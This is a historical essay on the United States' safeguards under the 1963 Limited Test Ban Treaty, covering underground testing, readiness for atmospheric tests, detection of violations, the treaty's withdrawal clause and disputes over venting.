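During the moratorium, nobody seems to have been responsible for regularly reporting whether the United States was keeping its ability to test. After 1963, both Congress and the Joint Chiefs checked. The Senate Armed Services Committee had a special subcommittee on nuclear safeguards. In August 1965, the subcommittee and members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded closed hearings on the status of the safeguards, according to the Congressional Record's *Joint Committee Meetings* (1965).

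The Chiefs sent the Secretary of Defense periodic reports on whether support for each safeguard was adequate. They sent the fifteenth on 19 July 1977, covering July 1975 to September 1976, and the sixteenth on 3 October 1979, covering the next two years.

| Safeguard | Report of July 1977 | Report of October 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| A: underground testing | marginally adequate | marginally adequate |
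| B: laboratories | marginally adequate | adequate |
| C: readiness for atmospheric tests | adequate | adequate |
| D: monitoring and intelligence | verdict still secret | verdict still secret |

The censored verdicts on Safeguard D were probably unfavourable. In 1979 the Chiefs wrote that current and planned improvements should meet the monitoring requirements in the early 1980s, which implies that the existing system did not yet meet them.

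The Chiefs measured each safeguard against its own wording, so they rated Safeguard A lower than Safeguard C, even though there were about 20 tests a year under A and none had taken place under C. President Ford had reduced Safeguard C to a "basic capability" in January 1976, which made it easier to satisfy. Safeguard A still called for comprehensive and aggressive testing, but the number of tests had fallen by more than half since 1968.

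The test programme needed the President's approval as well as money. In March 1977 the Joint Chiefs complained that an aggressive programme would be impossible until the National Security Council had a specific procedure for reviewing it. In May they ranked the warhead projects in case some tests had to be cut, but insisted that officials use the ranking only as a last resort. That autumn their chairman and the Secretary of Defense recommended that Carter approve a full year of tests at once, with an update after six months.

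The reports arrived ten months to a year after the period they covered, and the public could not read them. The Chiefs also wanted more testing, which gave them a strong reason to rate Safeguard A low. Still, the reports gave them a regular occasion to ask for money. In 1977 the Chiefs asked for more funds for the nuclear laboratories, and two years later they raised their rating of Safeguard B from marginally adequate to adequate. The reports do not establish that the request caused the improvement.

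### The arms race underground

Critics of Safeguard A said it had merely moved the arms race out of sight. The Senate staff wrote in 1971 that testing had become more frequent since the treaty and that the arms race was "only marginally restrained by the inconvenience" of working underground. Burr and Montford likewise conclude that the treaty helped both superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine.

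The safeguard of continued underground testing may have helped to delay a full ban. The treaty's preamble committed the United States to seek an end to all tests, yet five weeks after the signing Kennedy promised the Senate that underground testing would continue. According to ACDA (2025), the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history of its own work, nearly all the nonaligned countries at the 1964 disarmament talks supported a ban on underground tests large enough for seismographs to identify without inspections. The United States did not comment on this proposal. It also opposed any halt to underground testing without a formal agreement, because the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961 during an informal moratorium.

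The clearest evidence for the charge comes from Carter's negotiations. On 1 March 1977 the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised that testing continue during the talks and that a ban take effect only late enough to complete tests for key weapon systems. Since the laboratories always had new systems in development, a suitable date might never have come. In June 1978 the Chiefs considered even a three-year ban a serious military risk. They thought a new safeguards programme could offset part of that risk, provided the programme assured, among other things, that testing would resume when the ban expired.

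Other obstacles to a full ban were at least as large. The two sides had already failed to agree on inspections before the safeguards existed, and the United States still insisted on inspections in 1971. By then some scientists thought them unnecessary, as in the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Calls for Total Test Ban Without On-Site Inspection* (1972). Carter's talks ended after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan soured relations, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*. The treaty itself also reduced public pressure for a full ban. People had feared fallout, and most of the public lost interest once the superpowers tested underground, with only occasional leaks.

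The underground programme predated Safeguard A. The United States conducted 45 underground tests in 1964, about as many as in 1963. The Soviet Union also built up a large underground programme, though the safeguards did not apply to it.

Defenders reply that without Safeguard A there would have been no treaty. Burr and Montford believe that the Chiefs would have doomed it by testifying against it, and freedom to test underground was central to what the Chiefs wanted. The same freedom helped Khrushchev's government. When China attacked the treaty, it replied that the treaty did not prevent the Soviet Union from testing underground or enlarging its stockpile, according to the Senate debate on file at the CIA. In return, both countries gave up atmospheric tests for good. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 government study that tentatively estimated that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more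 than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

This is a convincing defence of the 1963 bargain, but less so of the 683 further tests. Safeguard A had no end date and no procedure for deciding when the country had learned enough, so the Chiefs were able to cite it in 1977 to argue that an aggressive programme was still essential. A promise to continue testing for a fixed period and then hold a review might have won their support just as well, though nobody appears to have offered one.

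### The limit of 1974 and the wording of 1990

In 1974, President Nixon's government and the Soviet Union negotiated the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the first treaty to restrict underground tests. It limited them to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Ford's government extended the limit to peaceful nuclear explosions in a second treaty in 1976, so that neither side could disguise a weapon test as an engineering project.

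The limit ruled out another test as large as Cannikin, and designers could no longer test the largest warheads at full yield. But it did not affect most of the programme, because so many tests were already below 20 kilotons. From 1976 to 1989, the United States still averaged about 16 tests a year and the Soviet Union about 20, even with its moratorium.

The Senate approved neither treaty for 16 years, though both governments pledged to observe the limit. Critics doubted Soviet compliance. *A Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, accused the Soviet Union of violations and objected that the treaty did not guarantee verification. The United States insisted on renegotiating the verification terms, and the Senate approved both treaties 98 to 0 on 25 September 1990.

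The Senate attached a declaration that restated the safeguards and gave them more formal standing than Kennedy's letter had, but weakened the promise to test. Safeguard A had called for "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground testing. The declaration changed this to "effective and continuing" programmes "within the constraints of treaties on nuclear testing". It also stated that the safeguards should be consistent with national interests and resources, which gave future governments a reason to spend less.

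Underground testing continued for two more years. In the autumn of 1992, Congress put a nine-month testing moratorium into a spending law, which President George H. W. Bush signed reluctantly. In Nevada, a crew had nearly finished preparing Icecap, a joint test with Britain, and the tower they had built for it was still standing decades later.

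## Keeping atmospheric tests ready, 1963 to 1993

Unlike underground testing, Safeguard C did not give the laboratories steady work. It required the government to keep paying for aircraft, islands, rockets and people to be ready for atmospheric tests that it had agreed not to conduct.

The Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department shared the job of keeping atmospheric tests ready. From 1965 they maintained and rehearsed the ability to drop test bombs from aircraft, and to launch some missiles, two months after the order to resume testing, which planners called "GO". Harold Brown had argued for the same two months in 1961. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Nevada Operations Office Planning Directive for Off-Continent Activities* (1970), an internal manual from the Las Vegas office that supported the programme, describes much of what the two organisations built and later gave up.

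### Lessons from 1962

The planners had recently seen how hard it was to restart testing without preparation. Operation Dominic, the Pacific series of 1962, cost more than $250 million, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's official history, *Defense's Nuclear Agency, 1947-1997* (2002). Kennedy had allowed three months for it, but it took six.

Sandia, the Albuquerque laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, bore part of the strain. Its staff packed and shipped 1.3 million pounds of equipment in six weeks, and its purchasing division worked 60 to 75 hours a week, according to *Genesis of the Readiness Program*, Sandia's exhibit on its own part in Safeguard C.

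The missiles caused the worst trouble. Thor, a ballistic missile that Sandia had adapted to carry test warheads to high altitude, malfunctioned so seriously that it was out of action for four months. On one attempt it burst into flames after lift-off, and its destruction scattered nuclear debris. Sandia worked around the clock for two months to design, build and fire a substitute rocket, Strypi. The Air Force chief of staff pointed out that by the last shots there were no spare Thors.

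The Dominic tests also suggested a cheaper way to stay ready. Aircraft measurements had worked so well late in the series that the Commission considered large ground installations, such as those on Christmas Island and Eniwetok, unnecessary (1964 annual report to Congress, cited in Mulkin's *In Flight*, a history of the Los Alamos eclipse expeditions). The United States could therefore keep most of its instruments on aircraft based in New Mexico and fly them to the Pacific when needed, rather than rebuild what it had lost at Eniwetok.

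### Aircraft, islands and planners

In 1963 the Air Force and the laboratories converted three jets of the Boeing 707 family into flying laboratories called NC-135s, one each for Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Each carried cameras, antennas and receivers for the signals from a test device, along with a console for the mission commander. A special Air Force unit at Kirtland base in Albuquerque stood ready to begin testing at any time. B-52 bombers would drop the devices, and smaller RB-57s would collect debris samples.

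The launch site for missile tests was Johnston Atoll, about 700 nautical miles from Honolulu. It had been a refuelling stop for aircraft and submarines in the Second World War, and the United States had launched missiles with nuclear warheads from it in 1958 and 1962. It had an airfield, launch pads, buildings for storing and assembling rockets, and equipment for receiving their signals.

The other sites were in Hawaii. Crews would assemble the bombs and load the B-52s at Barbers Point, a naval air station on Oahu, while the NC-135s would fly from Hickam Air Force Base. The Commission's range for instrument rockets, acquired in 1962 for Dominic, was on Kauai. The Commission also kept offices and stores in an area called Damon Tract.

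Joint Task Force 8, the military organisation that had run Dominic, continued to exist. On 30 June 1965 it had positions for 57 officers and 102 enlisted men. This was little more than 2 percent of the 6,847 positions at the Defense Atomic Support Agency, the Pentagon's nuclear weapons agency, but the task force's predecessor had almost disappeared during the moratorium.

The readiness programme also staffed the planning work that Ogle most regretted losing in 1959. A Pacific Planning Board looked for experiments that competed for the same space or resources and recommended compromises. About 150 scientists, officials and officers came to its 1966 meeting at Sandia to review the exercises.

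A smaller Logistics Planning Group, at the engineering contractor Holmes & Narver, kept the master copy of the plan for facilities and support, known as the Gray Book. The group also kept site plans for Johnston, Hawaii and the remoter islands, and a running comparison of what the tests would require with what the government had. The Commission and the Pentagon's nuclear agency jointly funded it.

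Other committees assessed the dangers of testing. One studied the waves an explosion might raise in the ocean. Another, made up of specialists in fallout, blast, eye burns from the flash, missile safety and radiation medicine, reviewed every operational plan for hazards. The Bravo fallout of 1954 had shown that the United States would need this work before any test, however urgent.

### Who owned which task

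On 14 September 1965 the Commission and the Defense Department signed an agreement that assigned each task to one of them. The Defense Department would provide transport, ships and aircraft, operational missiles and other delivery systems, long-distance communications, safety at the test site and weather data. The Commission would provide most of the nuclear devices and the equipment to arm, time and fire them. It would also protect the public outside the test area.

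The agreement also set out who would plan, pay for and maintain the bases. The Defense Department was mainly responsible for Johnston. The Department and the Commission shared most of the Hawaiian facilities, and the Commission looked after some outlying sites. The Commission had a scientific adviser for readiness, who coordinated its part of the plans and chaired the committee that reviewed the programme.

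During the moratorium, each organisation had cut the parts of the programme it controlled. A written division of labour made such cuts easier to notice, but the programme still depended on two budgets. The Commission had no bombers and the military had no test devices, so neither could maintain the capability if the other lost interest.

### Rehearsing with dummy bombs

Every year from 1964 to 1968 the task force ran a full-scale exercise in the Pacific. The 1967 exercise, Operation Paddlewheel, involved 971 people, 170 of them from Sandia.

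The exercises followed the steps of a real air drop. At Barbers Point, technicians prepared a test vehicle, which was a bomb casing with working arming and fuzing systems but no nuclear explosive. An Air Force crew wheeled it to a B-52 and lifted it into the bomb bay while laboratory staff watched. The drops took place at Kingman Reef, near Christmas Island. Devices inside the casing imitated the magnetic and radiation effects of an explosion, and companion vehicles sent measurements to the NC-135s, whose crews practised recording them.

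This was a serious rehearsal, and it covered much of what had gone wrong in 1961, when the equipment existed only as separate pieces that nobody had recently used together. But it mainly covered airdrops, which need no launch pad or booster, and after Dominic the planners knew that boosters were the least reliable part of testing. The programme did some work on boosters. In 1968 the readiness aircraft and receivers on Johnston tracked a modified Strypi that carried a re-entry vehicle, the part of a missile that brings the warhead back through the atmosphere.

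### The plan of October 1968

By then the government wanted different tests. In October 1968 it issued a revised plan, the National Nuclear Test Readiness Program, which listed what the United States would do if it resumed testing in the banned environments. The first events would take place two months after GO and the last 24 months after.

The list had a dozen entries. The Commission would drop its own series of devices from aircraft. The military would run "nuclear operational systems tests" and "nuclear tactical exercises", presumably with weapons from its own stock, since the 1965 agreement did not require the Commission to supply devices for them. The remaining entries covered tests at high altitude, near Kwajalein in the Marshall Islands and at high latitudes, effects on ships, ocean waves, craters and ground shock, protected structures, the survival of re-entry vehicles, and the electromagnetic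 pulse.

The electromagnetic pulse is a burst of radio energy from a nuclear explosion that can damage electronics over thousands of square miles. The United States had seen it on a large scale in Dominic, when a high-altitude shot called Starfish Prime affected street lights in Honolulu, more than 800 miles away. Much of a bomb's energy also travels as X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons at such heights, where there is little air to stop them. The treaty came into force before scientists had fully measured these effects.

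Most of the list was about what explosions do to weapons, ships and buildings, and relatively little was about new bombs. Designers could develop warheads in Nevada, so they had less need for air drops. The most urgent remaining questions were about missile defence, because both sides planned to destroy incoming warheads with nuclear explosions in or above the atmosphere. The new plan therefore shifted emphasis from air drops to high-altitude tests.

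The change made readiness harder to maintain. The United States could drop a bomb within two months because it had aircraft, casings and crews that had done it every year. A high-altitude test needed a missile, a launch pad, a special payload, and instruments to record how one weapon behaved while another exploded nearby. Some of those instruments did not exist yet. Equipment that had been adequate in 1965 was suited to the questions of 1962, so maintaining it was not enough.

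The two-month figure therefore applied only to the first tests in a series. A president who ordered a resumption of testing in late 1968 would have had some explosions within two months, but might have waited two years for some of the information he had left the treaty to get.

### Chasing eclipses

The scientists on the NC-135s found the exercises dull (Mulkin calls them "rather bland") and asked the Commission to let them study cosmic rays, the upper atmosphere and solar eclipses instead. They argued that such flights could replace simulations without reducing readiness. A jet could carry telescopes above the clouds and 80 percent of the atmosphere. It could also follow the moon's shadow and so extend the few minutes of total eclipse, typically by half. The Commission agreed, and the arrangement lasted until 1975.

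An eclipse was a good stand-in for a nuclear test because it comes at a fixed time, ends within minutes and allows no second attempt. The crew had to get an aircraft full of instruments to the right point in the sky at the right moment, with everything working.

The first expedition flew from American Samoa on 30 May 1965. The Los Alamos team, under the astrophysicist Art Cox, had to fit telescopes into a cramped aircraft without disturbing the equipment for its main mission. They built platforms to keep the images steady and arranged for the fuselage to be modified at Kirtland. Just before totality, high cloud was in their way. The pilot climbed above 40,000 feet using an emergency thrust setting generally reserved for war, and after landing he refused to let Cox see the fuel gauge. Ogle went along as the Commission's representative.

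All three laboratory aircraft flew off Brazil in November 1966 to observe a total eclipse, along with two aircraft from other agencies. The Livermore team had begun preparing more than a year earlier and made practice flights from Buenos Aires, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Airborne pursuit of a total eclipse*. A crosswind of 150 knots upset the planned speeds and made navigation very difficult. Los Alamos still recorded 160 seconds of total eclipse and Sandia just over three minutes, compared with less than two minutes for an observer on the ground.

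Some of the research was more closely connected with weapons. In 1967 one aircraft flew to Alaska and another to New Zealand to observe the northern and southern lights at the same time, at points joined by the earth's magnetic field. Sandia used its research flights to study the physics of nuclear bursts, the re-entry of space vehicles and the detection of nuclear tests by satellite.

The flights kept pilots, instrument builders and field crews in practice, and probably helped to keep good scientists in the programme. The civilian work at Nevada had done much the same during the moratorium. But the eclipse flights gave no practice to the people who would assemble a bomb, load it, predict its fallout or clear shipping from the area. Astronomers also know the date of an eclipse many years ahead, so a team that had spent a year preparing for one had not shown that it could respond to a surprise.

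The skills outlasted the arrangement. In 1979, four years after it ended, Los Alamos organised another eclipse flight in five weeks, on an aircraft used mainly by the Air Force's own weapons laboratory, though by then there was no test programme for such a team to join.

### The cuts of October 1969

In October 1969 the Commission and the Defense Department decided to spend less on readiness and accept a slower return to testing. Officials later testified that both technical reasons and budget pressure had led to the decision. The planners began rewriting the 1968 plan to match. They expected to allow five to six months, instead of two, for early tests of new devices, and 12 to 14 months for high-altitude tests connected with Spartan, the long-range interceptor of the planned American missile defence.

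The Atomic Energy Commission described what remained in September 1970:

| Part of the programme | State after the cuts |
|---|---|
| Johnston Atoll | Air Force in charge; test facilities on standby, rocket launchers in storage |
| Kauai rocket range | open under Sandia, but with no maintained stock of sampling rockets |
| Barbers Point | on loan to the naval base, except an assembly building and a store |
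| Hickam | a few trailers and huts for the NC-135s, the rest on loan to the base |
| Damon Tract | about two-thirds of the land on loan, with the Post Office among the borrowers |
| New instruments | prototypes only, with no purchases until an order to resume |
| Vehicles, workshop and construction equipment | mostly gone |
| Contractor support | down by about half |
| Joint exercises | none |

The Commission kept the right to take its buildings back, but it had disposed of most of its Pacific support equipment or put it to other uses. If testing had resumed, it would have had to buy or borrow most of what it needed, and the people, vehicles and instruments would have arrived only after it had the buildings back.

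The officials testified that the impact would be "primarily in terms of time", both before the first test and until the end of the series. They still thought their programme could supply the necessary answers, but admitted that its success would depend largely on the time available and that new tests might raise questions nobody had anticipated.

Safeguard C was supposed to reduce the time needed to resume atmospheric testing. In 1962 the United States, having let its overseas organisation fall apart, began atmospheric tests between seven and eight months after the Soviet Union did. The planners of 1970 proposed to be ready in five or six months. Since politics accounted for part of the delay in 1962, the programme's technical advantage over starting unprepared may have been smaller than those figures suggest.

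Still, this retreat was more careful than the one in 1959. Officials chose which parts to keep, estimated how the cuts would affect readiness time and testified about it. They kept some of the planners at Holmes & Narver and kept the aircraft flying. A temporary joint task force was to run the trial launch of a Thor from Johnston in September 1970, with an organisation much like that of 1962. The Pentagon told its nuclear agency to keep developing instruments that would take a long time to build. It was sensible to sell the trucks and protect this kind of work, which money could not quickly replace.

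Parts of the programme were also used for other work. The Air Force already ran an anti-satellite system, Program 437, on Johnston. The team that measured ocean waves helped with Cannikin, the large underground test in Alaska, and contributed to a network of tsunami gauges on Pacific islands. Equipment for detecting fallout in sea water and food was used to check fish and groundwater at Bikini, a former test site. These jobs preserved some skills at little extra cost, but they also left people and sites committed to other work when an order came.

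### Losing the word "promptly"

The second retreat was less orderly. According to Sandia, the government severely curtailed the programme in 1974, and funding ran out as it became clear that atmospheric testing would not resume. The Air Force then withdrew its support, and the laboratories could do little without its crews and aircraft.

In January 1976 President Ford redefined Safeguard C, according to Medalia, who cites a later memorandum between the two departments. The new wording called for "the maintenance of the basic capability to resume nuclear testing in the atmosphere" if national security required it. Sandia gives Ford's change as one reason the programme ended, but dates the end to 1975. Despite this discrepancy of a few months, it is fairly clear that most of the money had gone before the wording changed, and that Ford brought the promise into line with what was left. The three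 NC-135s went out of service in 1976.

Without "promptly", the safeguard no longer specified timing. Ford's version also dropped the "facilities and resources" that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for, and no longer mentioned a Soviet violation as an occasion for testing. A government could have met the new standard with some files, a few experienced people and an abandoned launch pad. In 1977 the Chiefs found support for the safeguard adequate.

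Because the safeguards stood outside the treaty, Ford needed neither the Senate's consent nor Moscow's.

### Three causes, at different times

Medalia gives three reasons for Ford's decision: underground tests had made atmospheric ones less important, atmospheric tests would probably have been unpopular, and staying ready to resume them promptly was expensive. All three are plausible, but they did not matter equally at every stage.

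The oldest of these reasons was that atmospheric testing was unpopular. Fear of fallout had already led officials to neglect it in 1959, and after 1963 a president who wanted such tests would also have had to leave a treaty that most of the world had signed. But the government built up its readiness in that same political climate, so public opinion alone cannot explain why it began to cut in 1969. Public opinion probably mattered more later. By 1974 the Soviet Union had not tested in the atmosphere for more than ten years, whatever part American readiness had played in that, and fewer people could imagine a president ordering atmospheric tests.

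The technical reason explains more about 1969. The air drops were the part of the programme most ready to resume, but they were meant for developing warheads, and underground tests had taken over most of that work. This made them the least useful part. The same reasoning did not apply to tests of high-altitude effects, so the planners moved towards those in 1968 and kept working on them after the cuts. The 1972 treaty on missile defences probably weakened this best remaining case for resuming atmospheric tests, because it restricted the system for which the Spartan tests were planned.

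Once other arguments had lowered the value of readiness, money shaped what happened to it. Underground testing also declined in those years, but it contributed to weapons, and a group of officials wanted the next result. The readiness program had no comparable users, and even its scientists valued the aircraft partly for astronomy. When officials had to find savings, they could halve the contractors, cancel the exercises and stop replacing rockets without losing anything people would miss that year.

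These causes also reinforced one another. Each cut lengthened the readiness time, and a capability that needed a year to produce its most important results was less useful in an emergency and harder to defend in the next budget. Because officials had no fixed readiness time to meet, they could change the target from two months to six, and then drop it, while still claiming to honour the safeguard.

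### The end in 1993

A remnant of Safeguard C survived for another 17 years. In September 1984 the Defense Department and the Department of Energy, which had inherited the Commission's weapons work, signed a memorandum on planning and support for the safeguard and on tests outside North America. In 1990 the Senate included Ford's version in its declaration on the two treaties that limited underground explosions. Sandia still made heavy use of the rocket range on Kauai for other work, and in the late 1980s its crews were launching a descendant of the Strypi rocket they had improvised in 1962.

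Congress ended the readiness programme after the Cold War. In November 1993 it passed the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1994, which barred the use of any funds to maintain the capability for atmospheric testing. House and Senate negotiators wrote that the United States "no longer needs to maintain the capability". They didn't claim that new technology had replaced atmospheric tests or that the programme cost too much.

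Congress established the stockpile stewardship programme in the same act. The United States kept its right to withdraw from the Limited Test Ban Treaty, but officials could no longer spend money on staying ready to test in the atmosphere.

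## Detecting a violation and leaving the treaty

A government that is ready to resume testing still needs grounds to do so. Under the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the United States would first have had to detect a signal, confirm that it came from a nuclear explosion and identify who was responsible. The president would then have had to decide whether the event justified leaving the treaty, give notice and order the tests. The Joint Chiefs asked for Safeguard D, better monitoring, to help with detection and attribution, and the treaty's withdrawal clause governed the notice. None of the safeguards covered the president's decision, though the Chiefs had warned in July 1963 how hard that decision would be.

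### Stations, aircraft and satellites

The Air Force already had a worldwide detection network when the Chiefs asked for improvements. It used acoustic, seismic, electromagnetic and radiological sensors (National Security Archive, 2013). Acoustic stations detected the low-frequency pressure wave that a large explosion sends through the air, and seismic stations recorded vibrations in the ground. Both worked quickly, but neither could prove on its own that an explosion was nuclear. Aircraft and ground stations could prove it by collecting radioactive particles, but the wind might take days to bring any within reach, if it did at all.

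The network needed sites in other countries. Under a programme called Clear Sky, the United States offered Britain equipment for stations in the United Kingdom, South Africa, Mauritius, Pakistan, Fiji and Australia. The British could admit to monitoring nuclear activity, but the American role was secret. Britain also wanted the agreement to include a promise to consult over any suspected violation. The Americans refused to include it, but in 1965 they accepted a separate note calling for immediate consultations after a "suspected breach".

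Detecting explosions in space required new instruments. The Pentagon's research agency ran a detection programme called Vela, whose first two satellites went into orbit in October 1963, a week after the treaty came into force. They carried detectors for the X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons that a bomb releases in space. Later Vela satellites also had light sensors pointed at the earth. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces a double flash, because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball and then becomes transparent, and few natural events produce a similar pattern of light.

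Even an improved network would miss some explosions and raise false alarms. The State Department's document list *August 1963* includes a table from that month of planned and improved capabilities to detect and identify tests "with 60–90% Probability". Later underground tests, which the treaty allowed, give some idea of the seismic errors. According to the Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory, published Western records have no well-documented location for 61 of the 340 underground tests at Semipalatinsk. The Soviet Union fired two tests there within ten seconds of each other on 17 occasions, and on 11 of those Western seismologists detected only one of the two. They also listed some earthquakes and chemical explosions as nuclear tests, including a March 1976 earthquake that appeared in many publications. Secret American stations may have been more accurate.

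### The suspicious events of June 1963

When the Chiefs wrote to McNamara on 16 July 1963, they had a recent example of doubtful evidence. *Message from President Kennedy to Macmillan, June 21* (1963) reports a second suspicious event near Semipalatinsk. Kennedy found it hard to avoid concluding that Khrushchev had probably ordered small atmospheric tests. The Soviet Union was still free to conduct them, but American and British negotiators were about to leave for Moscow, and Kennedy thought they might look foolish if neither government had said anything.

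He tentatively suggested two ideas. Washington could issue a mild statement that tacitly accepted very small atmospheric tests as the counterpart of its own underground tests, but that would look like approval of atmospheric testing. It could instead offer to suspend underground tests for a while if Khrushchev postponed his own tests, but that resembled the discredited moratorium.

Macmillan answered the next day, in *Message from Macmillan to President Kennedy, June 22*, that he hoped to avoid even a mild statement. He sensed Khrushchev was wavering and feared a private warning might push Khrushchev the wrong way. He would accept such a warning only if the evidence was "absolutely certain", and preferred to let the negotiators raise the subject at a suitable moment in Moscow.

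Ten days later Khrushchev declared a limited ban feasible, so Macmillan's caution did no harm and may have helped. But his main reason for caution was the value of the talks, and a president who suspected a violation of the treaty would have had similar reasons to keep quiet. What happened at Semipalatinsk is still unclear. Lamont-Doherty's summary of the official Russian list shows no underground tests there in 1963, but the list leaves out most experiments with a yield below one ton of TNT.

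The Joint Chiefs of Staff told McNamara that the June events illustrated the difficulties to expect under a treaty. Unless a violation was flagrant, they wrote, "a degree of ambiguity" would probably always remain. They expected three obstacles to withdrawal:

- American experts would have to agree firmly enough that a violation had occurred.
- The government would need evidence clear enough, and usable enough, to convince world opinion.
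- It would have to show that the violation harmed American security enough to justify leaving, while friendly and neutral countries urged it to overlook the matter.

A government may be unable to publish its best evidence of a violation without revealing how it got it, so that evidence may not be usable. Officials also disagreed about how much harm a violation would do. Seaborg's *Office Diary* (1963) records a White House meeting on 21 June at which Kennedy asked what the Russians could achieve in five to seven years of secret underground testing. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said that the British weapons scientist William Penney had concluded that such testing could not change the strategic balance. Paul Nitze of the Pentagon replied that the answer depended on what one meant by strategic balance.

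The Chiefs considered and rejected a treaty with detection thresholds, which would have allowed tests too small to detect. They expected endless arguments about whether an explosion had exceeded the limit, and feared that the Soviet Union could exceed it and the United States would be unable to prove it. The 150-kiloton limit of 1974 later led to such arguments.

In July the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a government willing to withdraw from the treaty on reasonable evidence. In August they asked only that the treaty allow such a withdrawal, and no safeguard committed a president to it. In July they also thought the Soviet Union could safely explode bombs of a few kilotons under water. But in August they judged that secret tests in the atmosphere or under water had "a fairly high probability of detection", depending on their size, and that cost and the risk of discovery would severely limit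 tests in space.

### The right to leave

The *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests In The Atmosphere* (1963) has no expiry date. Article IV lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty," have jeopardised its supreme interests. A withdrawing party must give the others three months' notice.

The negotiators argued over this wording for several days in Moscow. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, saw no need for a withdrawal clause, since any sovereign state could leave if it had to. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, insisted on one. They also had to allow for countries outside the treaty. The State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17* reports Hailsham saying that the Soviet Union had reservations about France and the United States had them about China.

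Gromyko then offered a clause that would let a party leave because of "extraordinary circumstances". George Ball, a senior State Department official, thought this would make the treaty look illusory to the Senate. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18*, he also said the Soviet Union had justified its return to testing in 1961 in much the same terms.

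On 19 July Harriman proposed replacing the phrase with a reference to a nuclear explosion in one of the prohibited environments, and adding a time limit so that no party could leave over an event in the distant past. The State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19* shows that Gromyko objected to pointing a finger at possible violators. Harriman replied that a country other than the three at the talks might cause the explosion, and hinted that the talks might break down over the issue. When Hailsham asked whether Gromyko would object to any mention of a nuclear event, even one that implied no violation, Gromyko said he would.

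The final text met both sides' main concerns. It does not mention violations or explosions, as Gromyko wanted, but the events that justify withdrawal must be related to the subject of the treaty. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* explains why Washington cared about having a withdrawal clause. A state always had the power to abandon a treaty when its supreme interests were in danger, but it had a right to do so only if another party violated the treaty, international law recognised an exception, or the treaty itself allowed withdrawal. Article IV gave the United States that right even when it could not prove a violation.

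The clause suited the Chiefs mainly because each party judges for itself whether events are extraordinary and need not prove anything, accuse anyone or explain its decision. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 requires more. According to *Article IX*, an official analysis of its withdrawal terms, a party must give six months' notice, inform the United Nations Security Council and state which extraordinary events led it to leave.

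The Chiefs also found 90 days short enough. An official at a State Department meeting on 21 July wrote in the department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963) that he had thought 60 to 90 days acceptable but would have preferred less. From 1965 the planners' readiness time was two months, which was shorter than the notice period. If a president had given notice and ordered preparations on the same day, the first bomb would have been ready to drop before the treaty stopped binding the United States. After the cuts of 1969, early tests of new devices would have needed five or six months of preparation, which was longer than the notice period.

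But the notice period only delayed a government that respected the treaty. A government planning a breakout (a sudden or secret return to a forbidden activity to gain a lead) could prepare in secret and then test without notice. The Chiefs worried about such an abrupt Soviet abrogation, and Article IV did nothing to prevent it. The United States could then have resumed testing without waiting three months, because Kennedy had reserved the right to do so "forthwith" after Soviet tests, but its response would have depended on Safeguard C.

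### Debris across borders

The most common disputes under the treaty concerned underground tests, which it permits only if they cause no radioactive debris outside the country that conducts them. Tests sometimes vented, meaning that gas and particles escaped through cracks in the ground. Before the signing, the negotiators had not discussed how to interpret the rule on debris. The Soviet Union later held that it covered only particles, while the United States applied it to gases as well.

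A Soviet test at Semipalatinsk on 15 January 1965 was the first serious case of a suspected violation. American seismic stations detected the explosion, and aircraft or ground stations in the Far East then collected debris. Senior officials debated whether the test had broken the treaty. On 19 January the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (1965) announced the venting and said that nobody would receive a measurable dose and that the State Department had asked Moscow for information.

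The same day, Secretary of State Dean Rusk raised the matter with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and suggested that Soviet scientists might have misjudged the explosion's yield or the depth it required. Dobrynin replied six days later that no debris had crossed the border. Rusk told him that it clearly had, and the United States repeated the point in a note in February but took no further action.

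Rusk had been generous, since the Russian list describes the test as a peaceful 140-kiloton explosion that made a crater, and the release probably didn't surprise its designers much. The United States also had reason to avoid a very strict reading of the treaty, since it planned similar explosions under Plowshare.

Detection and attribution had worked well, and the pattern continued for more than 20 years. The cases below are documented by the National Security Archive, except the last, which comes from *Soviet N-test attacked*, a March 1987 press report.

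| Test | What escaped | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| American, April 1966 | a cloud of gas that drifted towards the Midwest | a Soviet military newspaper condemned the incident |
| Soviet, October 1966 | debris from an explosion of about 1.2 megatons | Washington protested; Dobrynin denied there was a problem |
| American, December 1970 | particles that crossed into Canada | Moscow complained; the United States stopped testing for six months to improve containment |
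| Soviet, September 1971 | the worst Soviet release since October 1966 | private American protest; Soviet denial |
| Soviet, autumn 1973 | very large releases from two tests | private American protest in March 1974 |
| Soviet, autumn 1975 | debris from megaton-size tests | private American protest in December |
| Soviet, February 1987 | debris detected abroad | Washington publicly called it a violation |

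In early 1967 the Soviet government asked Washington to stop raising these incidents, because opponents could exploit them to undermine the treaty. Washington kept protesting but tried to do so secretly. In December 1971 an American official told a British diplomat that the United States wanted a record to show Congress, better containment at Soviet sites and an answer to Soviet propaganda. He also wanted to remind Moscow that a "gentlemen's agreement" not to publicise venting served both countries. The Archive's editors think this was probably an established habit rather than an explicit deal. American officials worried that publicity would increase opposition to all nuclear testing.

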